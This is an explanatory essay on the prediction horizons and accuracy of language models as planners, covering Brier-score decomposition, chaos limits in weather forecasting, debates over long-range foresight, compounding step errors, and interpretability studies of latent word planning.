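# How far ahead and how accurately future language models could predict the consequences of actions, and what that implies for machine planning

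## What it means to predict consequences, and how horizon and accuracy are measured

Predicting the consequences of an action means giving a probability for some outcome, assuming someone takes that action in a particular situation. A doctor does this when she tells a patient that an operation will probably relieve the pain. Any system that plans must do it too, because whether a plan works depends on what its steps bring about. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give a probability for almost any such outcome that a user can describe in words. People disagree about how accurate these probabilities are and how far into the future they stay accurate, partly because they define accuracy and horizon differently.

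### How a language model comes to predict anything

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make each token that came next in the text slightly more probable. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

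Much human writing describes actions and their consequences, so a network that predicts such writing well has to learn something about consequences. But its next-token probabilities estimate what text comes next, and only indirectly what happens in the world. If shopkeepers write about their successful price cuts but not their failed ones, a model that imitates their writing perfectly will overestimate how often price cuts succeed.

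Finetuning is further training of an already trained network on a narrower objective. Developers may use examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely (such as a program that passes its tests, or a probability that turned out close to the truth).

After training, a model's performance also depends on inference compute, meaning computation at the time of use, and on scaffolds. Each token takes one pass through the network, and a single pass can do only a limited amount of calculation. A model that first writes out intermediate reasoning, its chain of thought, gets many passes before it answers and can use its own partial results. This uses more inference compute, as does drawing twenty answers and averaging them. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, a memory and sometimes copies of itself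 to call. Scaffolds matter for forecasting because a search tool can supply information from after the training text ends, which the weights don't contain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the science by more than 100 independent experts, found that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the pretraining stage and from inference compute, and less from larger models alone.

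### The planning loop

Suppose a shop sells 200 jars of coffee a week at $10 each and pays $6 a jar, for a weekly profit of $800. The owner is considering cutting the price to $9. A planner, human or machine, would list possible actions (keep the price or cut it), predict the result of each, assign each result a value, and choose the action with the highest-valued result. AI researchers call the part of a system that makes these predictions its world model, and they call choosing actions by comparing such predictions model-based planning.

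At $9 the shop earns $3 a jar. Suppose the planner gives a 70% chance that sales rise by 10%, for a profit of $660, and a 30% chance that they rise by 50%, for a profit of $900. The weighted average is $732, so the shop should keep its current price. If the chance of the 50% rise is 60% instead, the average becomes $804 and the shop should switch to $9. The recommendation changes only because the prediction does, since the options and the owner's wish for profit are the same in both cases.

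The price cut may also have effects after the first week. A rival across the street may match it, and customers who stocked up may buy less next month. Past price cuts are an imperfect guide to the effects of a new one because shops tend to cut prices when trade is already bad, so what usually accompanies a cut can differ from what the cut causes. The owner can work around this by cutting the price for a week, checking sales and planning again. Replanning lets a planner rely on short predictions as long as its mistakes are reversible, but it would not help an owner who had signed a ten-year lease on larger premises.

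### Four units of horizon

How far ahead can a model see? Researchers answer in at least four units.

| Unit | Measure | What it counts | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Internal look-ahead | How many tokens or reasoning steps ahead a model's hidden states (the numbers inside the running network) already carry information about its own output | Early in a sentence for a poster, the hidden states already carry a trace of the word that will end it |
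| Steps | Step horizon | How many successive steps a model can predict or carry out before its success rate falls below a stated level | Changing forty labels, till codes and web pages in a row without a slip |
| Calendar time | Prediction horizon | How far ahead forecasts still beat a base-rate forecast, which uses only how often such events happen | Sales forecasts that beat the long-run average for next month but not for next year |
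| Human working time | Task time horizon | The length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate | A pricing study that would take an analyst six hours |

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's task time horizon, which is easy to confuse with the prediction horizon because both are given in hours and days. A model might finish the analyst's six-hour study in ten minutes using only last year's receipts, without needing to know what will happen six hours from now. A person can answer "will this shop still exist in five years?" in under a minute, even though the answer is a prediction about five years ahead. A model's task time horizon could therefore grow tenfold without any change in the quality of its forecasts of next spring.

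Horizon can also be counted in steps. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, a chain of H steps succeeds with probability p^H, which falls to one half at H = ln(0.5)/ln(p). That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes that past a certain accuracy, small gains per step can lead to very large gains in length, though it also reports that real models do not keep a constant accuracy over a long task and may correct their own mistakes. These gains come from making fewer mistakes on steps the model could already do. A forecast of next year's coffee price can also fail because of an event that has not happened yet, such as a frost in Brazil.

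Internal look-ahead differs from the others because it concerns what the model itself is about to write. A model might choose the last word of a poster long before writing it and still be unable to predict whether the poster will attract anyone.

### Detail

At $9 the shop must sell 267 jars a week, a third more than now, to make its old profit. From the forecast "sales will rise", the owner can't tell whether the price cut would achieve that. With the forecast "sales will rise 8 to 12% by March", she can see that the cut would lower her profit if that forecast is right, and decide against it.

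The detailed forecast is less probable because a rise of 8 to 12% by March is only one of many ways sales can rise. Suppose the forecaster's best guess is a 10% rise by March, with errors that follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is 5 percentage points. She should then give about 98% to "sales will rise" and only 31% to the narrow range. If she learns a great deal about coffee drinkers and halves her typical error, the probability of the vague forecast goes from 98% to almost 100%, while that of the narrow one goes from 31% to 58%. Improvements in foresight are therefore easier to see on detailed questions.

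Weather forecasters have long taken the specificity of a forecast into account when checking it. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research sorts forecasts by specificity, among other things, and lists suitable checking methods for each type. One of its examples is a yes/no forecast of fog. A horizon in calendar time means little unless the level of detail is also given. Anyone can predict years ahead that July in Paris will be warmer than January, but even the best forecasters can't reliably predict rain on a particular afternoon more than a couple of weeks ahead.

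### The Brier score and what it is made of

The standard measure of accuracy for probabilities comes from the U.S. Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters to announce something other than what they believed, and he looked for a score that would not. For a yes/no event, write 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, a forecaster who always states 50% gets 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong gets 1. (Brier's own formula gives figures twice as large. He scored ten rain forecasts at 0.19, against 0.42 for stating the base rate of 30% every time; on today's scale those are 0.095 and 0.21.)

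*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a design for a benchmark of AI forecasters, shows that the score rewards honesty. If the event's true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is zero only when p equals q, so stating any other probability makes the expected score worse.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. If ten branches of the coffee shop are about to cut their prices, a forecaster could state the probability that each branch's sales will rise by more than a third.

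| Stated probability | Branches | Sales jumped | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

In the first row, three jumps with a squared error of 0.04 each and two failures with 0.64 each add up to 1.40. The second row adds up to 0.80 by the same method. Dividing the total of 2.20 by the ten forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.22.

Murphy's first part, reliability, is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency. The name misleads, because it measures calibration error and lower is better. Here it is half of (0.8 − 0.6)², since only the first row is off, which makes 0.02. The second part is discrimination: the average squared gap between each row's observed frequency and the overall frequency of 40%. Both rows lie 0.2 away, so it is 0.04, and higher is better. (Murphy's word for it was "resolution", which has nothing to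 do with detail.) The third part, uncertainty, is the overall frequency times its complement, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and belongs to the questions whoever answers them. Then:

Brier score = reliability − discrimination + uncertainty

0.22 = 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the same figures more intuitively. Relabelling the 80% forecasts as 60%, the rate at which they came true, improves the score by 0.02 to 0.20, and this improvement is the reliability term. Forecasting 40% for every branch gives a score of 0.24, and the 0.04 difference between that and 0.20 is the discrimination term. Siegert also notes that when analysts group different probabilities into bins, the three parts no longer add up exactly.

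The distinction between calibration and discrimination matters because one can change without the other. In the experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells were cancerous, before and after they saw the predictions of a neural network that was right about 94% of the time. In the group that saw the network's original, rather cautious probabilities, calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 on a later test without the network. Their discrimination rose by 0.010, which was not credibly more than in the groups that saw other versions of the same predictions. Mostly they had learned to give less extreme probabilities. A planner can often improve its calibration in a similar way, by adjusting its probabilities to fit its track record, but this adjustment won't help it distinguish the branches of a plan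 where a price cut works from those where it doesn't.

### Why a low score can mean very little

In 1884 J. P. Finley of the U.S. Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, 96.6% of which were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, because there had been only 51 tornadoes (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

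The Brier score has the same problem. If Finley's forecasts are read as probabilities of 1 and 0, they score 0.034, which looks very good beside the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. But always forecasting the base rate of 1.8% scores 0.018, which is better. Finley could tell when a tornado was more likely, but his overconfidence more than cancelled that advantage. A tornado came on 28 of the 100 occasions when he forecast one, and on 23 of the 2,703 when he did not. Had he stated probabilities of 28% and 0.9% instead of certainties, he would have scored about 0.015 and beaten the base rate.

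Most actions have no dramatic consequences, so planners regularly have to predict events that rarely happen. A system that gave every email a near-zero chance of starting a lawsuit would earn an excellent Brier score but would not identify the few emails that were likely to start one.

The usual remedy is to report a score relative to a simple baseline. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an analysis of luck and skill in prediction tournaments, treats this baseline as the "lazy" forecaster to beat. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) compared several language models with a baseline on questions from the betting site Polymarket, without giving the models access to news. On questions that closed after the training data ended, four now superseded Claude models had Brier scores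 between 0.183 and 0.192. Predicting the base rate scored about 0.216, so the models' skill scores were between 11% and 15%.

In their breakdown, Claude Opus scored 0.207 on questions that closed by the end of 2024, whose answers may have been in its training data, and a better 0.193 on questions that closed from mid-2025 on. The score improved even though discrimination fell from 0.048 to 0.034, because calibration error dropped from 0.023 to 0.012 and the outcomes of the later questions were more lopsided, which lowered uncertainty from 0.233 to 0.215.

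Whether a forecast beats a baseline, and by how much, depends on the baseline chosen. Siegert scored forecasts of average European summer temperature, made one to three months ahead, with a version of the Brier score for continuous quantities. The forecasts had an error of 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.22 for the long-run average and 0.18 for a simple rule that extrapolates from the previous summer. Changing the baseline from the long-run average to this rule reduced the score's discrimination term by nearly half. A prediction horizon will also shrink when a tester replaces a weak baseline with a decent one.

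Claims that a model's forecasts have improved can also be misleading. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares language models finetuned on different scoring rules and finds that similar gains in Brier score can come from less systematic bias, less random noise, or more information about the outcomes. Only the last of these is the kind of foresight a planner needs to tell a good action from a bad one.

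To judge a claim that models now predict further ahead, we need to know its unit, level of detail and baseline. We then need evidence of which of the four horizons is growing, what makes it grow, and what limit it is approaching.

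## What theory says about the limits of prediction

A forecaster can fail to predict far ahead for two different reasons. The world may magnify differences too small for anyone to measure, so that even a perfect reasoner would soon be guessing. The forecaster may also make a mistake somewhere in a long chain of reasoning, which a more careful one would avoid and so predict further ahead. Each limit has its own formula, and the two formulas differ greatly in how much an improvement extends the forecast horizon.

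### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures today's state with an error δ₀. After a time t, the error in her forecast is about δ₀e^(λt), where λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Her forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches Δ, the largest she can tolerate. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

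T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

In their mathematical review *Predictability*, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues point out that T, how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted, depends mostly on λ, the rate at which small errors grow. The initial error δ₀ and the largest acceptable error Δ have less effect because they enter only through a logarithm.

If errors double every two days, λ is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who knows the temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees then has a horizon of ten days, because her error can double five times before it gets too large. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of her measurements extends that horizon by ln(10)/λ, which is only about 6.6 days.

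She could also accept ten times the error, which would extend her forecast by the same 6.6 days. But an error of 32 degrees is bigger than the usual difference between two days picked at random from the same season. At that point she would do just as well with the average for the time of year, the base-rate forecast that meteorologists call climatology. Loosening the tolerance therefore can't extend her prediction horizon beyond a certain point.

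Working out every possible future would help a forecaster only for a short time. In the simplest chaotic systems, the number of distinguishable futures that can follow from one measured state grows like e^(λt), the same rate at which small measurement errors grow. With a doubling time of two days, there are 32 futures after ten days and about a million after forty.

Boffetta and colleagues give several reasons why the formula is only a rough guide. It holds only while errors are tiny. The Lyapunov exponent is a long-run average, and errors grow faster in some situations than in others. Forecasters also don't know the laws of most systems exactly, which adds an error that better measurements can't remove. And in the many systems that combine fast and slow processes, the predictability time may be unrelated to the exponent (*Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times*). For example,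 gusts of wind are unpredictable within seconds, but we can still predict that winter will be colder than summer.

### The weather as a measured case

Meteorologists have checked their forecasts against the outcome every day for decades, so they know better than forecasters in any other field how far ahead they can predict. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put the practical limit at about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier. Meteorologists usually count a forecast as skilful while its pattern of departures from normal has a correlation of at least 60% with the observed pattern.

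They then tested how far ahead a nearly perfect forecaster could predict the weather. Using the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), they ran sets of ten forecasts from slightly different starting states and measured how quickly the forecasts diverged. When the starting states differed by about as much as today's measurement errors, the forecasts became as different as randomly chosen weather after 10 to 12 days. When the differences were a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. In one of these runs, a change to the starting state that was probably too small for any future instrument to detect led, fifteen days later, to extreme cold over most of the United States and slightly mild weather in northern Europe, which is where the extreme cold actually occurred.

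So a tenfold improvement bought three to five days, and further improvements would buy almost nothing. The reason is visible in the equation that Zhang's group fitted to the growth of the error ε, measured as a share of its maximum:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

The α term represents ordinary exponential growth. The β term represents errors that spread upwards from thunderstorms and other small-scale motion, however well the forecaster knows the large-scale state. While ε is small, ε + β/α grows like e^(αt), so β/α acts like an extra measurement error that nobody can remove. When Zhang's group set the starting error in their fitted equation to one part in ten billion, the curve was almost the same as for the tenfold improvement.

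The horizon also gets shorter as predictions get more detailed. In the same experiments, features smaller than 200 km across became unpredictable in less than three days, and features smaller than 1,000 km in less than ten days.

Other meteorologists dispute whether two weeks is a real barrier. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather. For many dates in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the recorded starting state to reduce the error. These adjustments cut the ten-day error by 86%. In the longest runs, forecasts stayed above the 60% threshold for 27.5 days and had detectable skill for 33 days.

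These forecasts rely on hindsight, since the adjustment needs the later weather as an input. When Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted starting states to a different neural network, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so part of the adjustment must have been correcting GraphCast's own faults. Adding the year's average adjustment to every starting state, which is closer to what a working forecaster could do, reduced errors by only 1 to 2%. The experiment weakens the case for a hard limit at two weeks, at least for weather patterns large enough to show up on GraphCast's coarse grid, but nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in advance.

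ECMWF began issuing weather forecasts from its own neural network in 2025. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that its medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15% smaller than the physics-based model's. For rain, the improvement is equivalent to forecasting half a day to a day further ahead. That is a large gain by the standards of meteorology, but a big change in method still extended the horizon by no more than a day.

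Weather becomes much harder to predict beyond two weeks. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Weather Quest* that at two to six weeks, the starting state and slowly changing surroundings give forecasters only limited help. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that AI models built for ordinary weather forecasting often do worse than climatology after about ten days.

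The AI Weather Quest is a competition in which teams forecast temperature, pressure and rain three and four weeks ahead. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that in the first season, in autumn 2025, the rain forecasts of all six participating weather centres did worse than climatology, even after correction for known biases. The winning entry, which combined two statistically corrected forecasts, beat the centres on every variable. In the winter season, 7 of the 18 eligible teams scored above climatology overall, according to ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026), and ECMWF has since reported that the number of such teams grew over the year. Some information about the weather is evidently still available three and four weeks ahead. Teams have extracted it largely by correcting and combining existing forecasts, and the best teams have extracted enough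 to beat climatology.

### Do better forecasters lose their advantage at long range?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that, as with weather, the further ahead we predict the consequences of actions, the more uncertainty there is that no amount of thought can remove. At some point the best available forecast is a simple rule of thumb, which an ordinary forecaster can use as well as a brilliant one. They conclude that better information processing helps less as the horizon grows, and that future AI systems will have their greatest advantage over people at horizons that are not too long.

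The equation from weather forecasting shows how this could happen. Suppose one forecaster starts with an error of 10% of the maximum and another with 1%, and errors double every two days while they are small. Suppose also that β is zero, which favours the better forecaster.

| Days ahead | Ordinary forecaster's error | Better forecaster's error | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 9 |
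| 6 | 47% | 7% | 40 |
| 10 | 78% | 24% | 54 |
| 20 | 99% | 91% | 8 |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

At first both forecasts are good enough for most purposes. Around day ten the better forecaster has a large advantage, but by day thirty she has none. Barak and Edelman quote similar advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments. He tells people who want to become superforecasters (those who are consistently among the most accurate in such tournaments) to work on questions of intermediate difficulty, skipping the "clocklike" ones that a rule of thumb can answer and the "cloud-like" ones that nobody can.

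Tetlock's advice concerns how difficult a question is, which is different from how far ahead it looks. "Will the sun rise on this date in 2090?" is a distant question but a clocklike one. The middle zone between clocklike and cloud-like questions can also shift over time. A question about next week's weather was cloud-like in 1950 and is routine today.

Barak and Edelman have thinner evidence from other fields. They say that macroeconomic forecasting seems to follow the same pattern as the weather, but they give no figures. For leadership, they compare men's average scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests across occupations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, economists about 1, chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees 0.85, and members of parliament 0.7. The chief executives nonetheless earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman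 argue that if quick information processing were the key to long-range decisions, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the distribution, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

This is weak evidence about foresight. The doctors also average well below 3 standard deviations, yet nobody concludes that intelligence is of little use in medicine. An occupation's average also reflects who wants the job, who gets chosen and what other talents it needs. Among the executives, scores rise with firm size, from 0.4 standard deviations in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra ability is of no use in top jobs. And differences among Swedish men may be a poor guide to the abilities of an AI system that can read everything ever written about an industry.

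Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), thinks Barak and Edelman misapply chaos theory. Many chaotic systems, such as the weather, stay within a fixed range of states. The probabilities of those states eventually settle into a stationary distribution that doesn't depend on the starting point, so forecasts of distant weather end up as climatology. But wealth and technology have grown for centuries without yet reaching a limit that matters on a human timescale. Kosoy accepts that physics must eventually stop this growth, but argues that there is plenty of room for a superior long-term planner until then.

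Because growth compounds, an economy that grows by 2% a year is 2.7 times as large after fifty years, while one that grows by 3% is 4.4 times as large. If a policy adds that one percentage point, its effect increases with time, unlike the effect of a small disturbance in the weather, which is eventually lost in normal variation. A planner who can identify such policies may have a larger advantage after fifty years than after five.

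Barak replied that one can split such a system into a predictable part and a chaotic part. He said the predictable part may well keep growing, but a fairly simple baseline approximates it best, and in the long run the rest is noise. He added that complex rules tend to be more sensitive to noise than simple ones, and that there are theorems to this effect.

A standard example compares two rules for turning 101 yes-or-no facts into a prediction. One follows the majority. The other depends on whether the number of yeses is odd, so a single wrong fact reverses the answer. If each fact independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority rule gives the same answer as it would with perfect information about 94% of the time. The odd-or-even rule does so about 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. An elaborate plan in which every move depends on the exact outcome of the previous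 one is more like the second rule, and Barak is right that noise would ruin it.

But a complicated rule need not be fragile. A neural network that weighs ten thousand weak clues about a country's economy is very complex, yet it may be about as robust to noise as a majority vote. Barak's reply also doesn't address how to compare policies, which is what a planner most needs to do. The baseline "the economy will grow by 2% a year" can predict total growth quite well, but it can't help a planner choose between policies because it gives the same number for all of them.

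Kosoy replied that Barak's claim remained suspect until someone made it more rigorous. She added that the world contains processes on many timescales at once, and that the state each fast process settles into acts as a kind of control signal for a slower one. A planner can therefore start with the slowest processes and work back to the fast ones. A city council planning a metro line does something like this. It doesn't need to predict the traffic on a particular morning in 2050 to decide roughly where people should live in thirty years, then where the line should run, and then which plots of land to buy this year.

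Seasonal weather forecasting lends this some support. Forecasters can make useful predictions about the coming season largely because the temperature of the tropical Pacific changes slowly and affects the weather elsewhere. In 2025 the Pacific was close to its normal state, and Haiden and Chevallier found that the skill of ECMWF's seasonal forecasts was modest as a result. So slow processes can carry information well past the two-week horizon when they are in an unusual state. We can't tell from this example whether a cleverer forecaster would extract much more from them than a simple rule does, which is the point Barak disputes.

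Another objection, from a reader's comment on the original essay, is that an AI system has to find only one long-range strategy that works. A forecaster in a tournament must answer the questions she is given, but a planner can choose plans whose distant results are easy to predict. For example, someone who wants money in thirty years can buy a government bond instead of working out which start-up will succeed. An argument about the average long-range question therefore doesn't rule out a large advantage on the few questions a clever planner would choose to rely on.

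A good test would ask forecasters of very different ability, including several generations of language models, the same kinds of question about events one month, one year, five years and further ahead. If Barak and Edelman are right, the gap between strong and weak forecasters should close as the questions get more distant, until both are about as accurate as a simple baseline. If Kosoy is right, the gap should stay open for quantities that grow or change slowly. Some questions would have to ask about the effects of particular choices, because a trend line cannot predict those effects. Barak and Edelman suggest an easier test, which is to measure how noise affects the relative performance of simple and complex models trained by reinforcement learning.

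For now, I think the weather is strong evidence that their curve is right for detailed predictions of a chaotic system with a fixed range.

The essay offers a plausible analogy for economies, technologies and institutions, but little data. Kosoy's objection gives a specific reason the analogy might fail.

### Errors made by the predictor

Now suppose that the world is perfectly orderly and only the predictor makes mistakes. Long division is like this, and so is following a recipe or tracing who owes money to whom through a hundred transactions. Setting the earlier formula for a chain of independent steps, p^H, equal to any success rate s, and not just to one half, gives the step horizon:

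H = ln(s)/ln(p)

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so H is about ln(1/s) divided by the error rate per step, 1 − p. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long, which is why it rose from 69 steps to 693 in the earlier example.

How many steps ahead a predictor can go also depends heavily on the success rate the user requires. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it can go 693 steps at a required success rate of 50%, but only about 105 at 90% and about 10 at 99%. A planner whose mistakes would be serious therefore has a much shorter horizon than the one calculated at 50%.

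In 2023 Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued that language models can't become reliable over long outputs unless their design changes. Suppose that each token a model writes has a small chance e of taking the text off every path that leads to a correct answer. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

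The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the chance of error is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* states both assumptions before using the same formula to reach a much more hopeful conclusion.

Errors in practice tend to cluster. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks, and gets 98% of steps right on the other half because it has misunderstood something about them. Its average accuracy is 99% per step. If its errors were independent, it would complete a 693-step task about once in a thousand attempts. But it completes every task it understands, so its success rate is 50%. Dependence between errors can also hurt performance. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models without a chain of thought became more likely to err once their input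 contained their own earlier mistakes.

The assumption about repair matters even more. A model that is 99% accurate per step but notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors can predict as far ahead as one that is 99.9% accurate and fixes none. A wrong token is seldom fatal, since the model can write "no, that's wrong" and start again. On LeCun's assumptions, a model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and gets the right answer nine times out of ten would need a chance of fatal error below about one in 475,000 per token. It seems more likely that the model makes many mistakes and catches most of them.

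But a model can repair only the mistakes it can detect. A programmer can run a program and see it crash, but someone who misjudges in March how a rival will respond to a price cut in June may not find out until June, and until then the rest of the plan will depend on that mistake. Repair therefore helps more with carrying out tasks that give quick feedback than with predicting distant consequences.

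A planner can also shorten the chain by planning in larger steps. A journey from London to Rome takes many thousands of muscle movements, and at 99% accuracy each, even a thousand in a row would succeed only about once in 23,000 attempts. A traveller plans it as perhaps ten steps, such as taking the train to the airport and boarding the plane, and at 99% each, all ten succeed about 90% of the time. Each step is that reliable because the traveller can see where she is putting her feet and correct small errors as she goes. Without those corrections, planning in larger steps would not make the journey more likely to succeed.

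LeCun's argument is best treated as a prediction about how success rates change as tasks get longer. If the chance of error is the same at every step, and errors are independent and can't be corrected, the logarithm of the success rate should fall linearly with the number of steps. The line would flatten out if errors clustered or could be corrected, and steepen if errors made later ones more likely.

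### Why the two limits respond so differently to improvement

We can compare a forecaster with a ten-day horizon and a predictor that gets 99% of steps right when both improve by the same proportion.

| Error cut to | Chaos horizon, errors doubling every 2 days | Step horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 days | 69 steps |
| 1/10 | 16.6 days | 693 steps |
| 1/100 | 23.3 days | 6,931 steps |
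| 1/1,000 | 29.9 days | 69,314 steps |

The forecaster's horizon in days grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, while the predictor's horizon in steps grows in inverse proportion to its error rate. To double her ten-day horizon, the forecaster needs measurements 32 times as accurate, and to double it again she needs them more than 32,000 times as accurate as the ones she started with. The predictor only needs to halve its error rate for each doubling. A hundredfold increase in a model's step horizon therefore does not imply that its forecasts of real events will reach close to a hundred times as far.

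How much further ahead a system can predict when it makes smaller errors depends on whether its earlier errors grow. Suppose each step of a prediction multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds a new error of size ε. If a is 1, errors simply add up, and the total reaches a tolerance Δ after Δ/ε steps. With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 0.01 per step, that is 100 steps, and cutting the error to 0.001 per step raises it to 1,000. If a is 1.1, existing errors grow by 10% at each step, and the total reaches the tolerance after ln(1 + 0.1Δ/ε)/ln(1.1) steps. The same reduction in error then raises the number of steps only from about 25 to about 48.

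If each step multiplies the existing error by a factor a that is less than 1, old errors shrink. With a at 0.9 and a new error of 0.01 added at each step, the total never exceeds 0.1, so the prediction stays within its tolerance however many steps there are.

All three cases can occur in one coffee shop. If the owner counts her stock every week and orders accordingly, last week's ordering error mostly disappears. If she mistypes an amount in her accounts, the error stays unchanged until someone finds it. If she cuts her price slightly too far, a rival may respond with a bigger cut, and within a month both may be charging far less than either expected.

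## Laboratory tests of how far ahead models look

Most laboratory tests use tasks such as board games or running sums, where fixed rules determine the result of each step. These tasks are not chaotic, so any limit on how far ahead a model can look comes from the model itself. Researchers have measured this limit in the network's hidden states, in the reasoning that models write out, and in how fast success rates fall as tasks get longer.

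### Choosing a word before writing it

A model that continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "a" or "an" before the noun. Unless it guesses the article, its hidden states must already contain some information about the word "accountant". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used sentences like this one to look for planning that models never write down.

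One definition of planning in language models has two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that something in the hidden states causes the model to write a particular word at least two tokens later. The second, backward planning, is that it also causes the model to write words in between that prepare for the later word. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may immediately activate a representation of Austin, which may later make it write "Austin". But the model would write "is" in between whatever the capital's name, so this is only forward planning.

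Earlier researchers often accepted weaker evidence. They trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict a later word from the language model's hidden states, and inferred planning if it succeeded. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning. Probes can also detect information that is contained in the network but never used by it.

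Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find what causes a model to predict a particular next word. Transcoders are extra networks that imitate parts of the original one using a long list of features, most of which are zero at any given moment. Each feature tends to respond to a single concept, so a person can label it by reading the texts that activate it most. Hanna and Ameisen then traced how the features activate one another between the prompt and the next word. In the largest model they traced, features for "accountant" activated other features that make "an" more likely.

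Researchers tested five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it. The two smallest always wrote "a", even where "an" was correct. The next two sometimes wrote "an" correctly, and only the 14-billion-weight model did so in more than 80% of cases. The smaller models often identified the coming word but failed to choose the article that matched it. In a similar task about dogs, some of them could calculate that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

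Changing the features by hand showed that they influenced whether a model wrote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set the "accountant" features to zero in sentences that a model had got right, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the same features by five in sentences that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because a model can write the more common word without planning ahead.

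These results concern plans that reach one word past the next. A rhyming couplet requires a longer plan, because the second line should lead up to its last word. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans this way. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the model activated a feature for "rabbit", then wrote a line about hunger that ended with that word.

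Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete. The 14-billion-parameter model found a proper rhyme for about 60% of them. They then intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and boosting those for an unrelated one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows that they were planning the rhyme before they wrote the second line.

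If the models had also planned backward, the altered second line should have led more naturally to a word with the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and altered lines and let the model finish each, while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines. The features they traced explain this result by showing that the ending has little influence on how the model writes most of the line. The model then detects that the line is nearly over and retrieves the rhyme from the line before.

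In a last experiment, Hanna and Ameisen boosted features for particular words while the models continued simple stories. The larger models prepared a whole phrase for the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream", in only a few cases. They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion weights. One reason may be that models in pretraining always predict the next token from correct text. Even if a model fails to prepare for "accountant", the text already has "an" in front of it, so the model is rarely penalized for not preparing.

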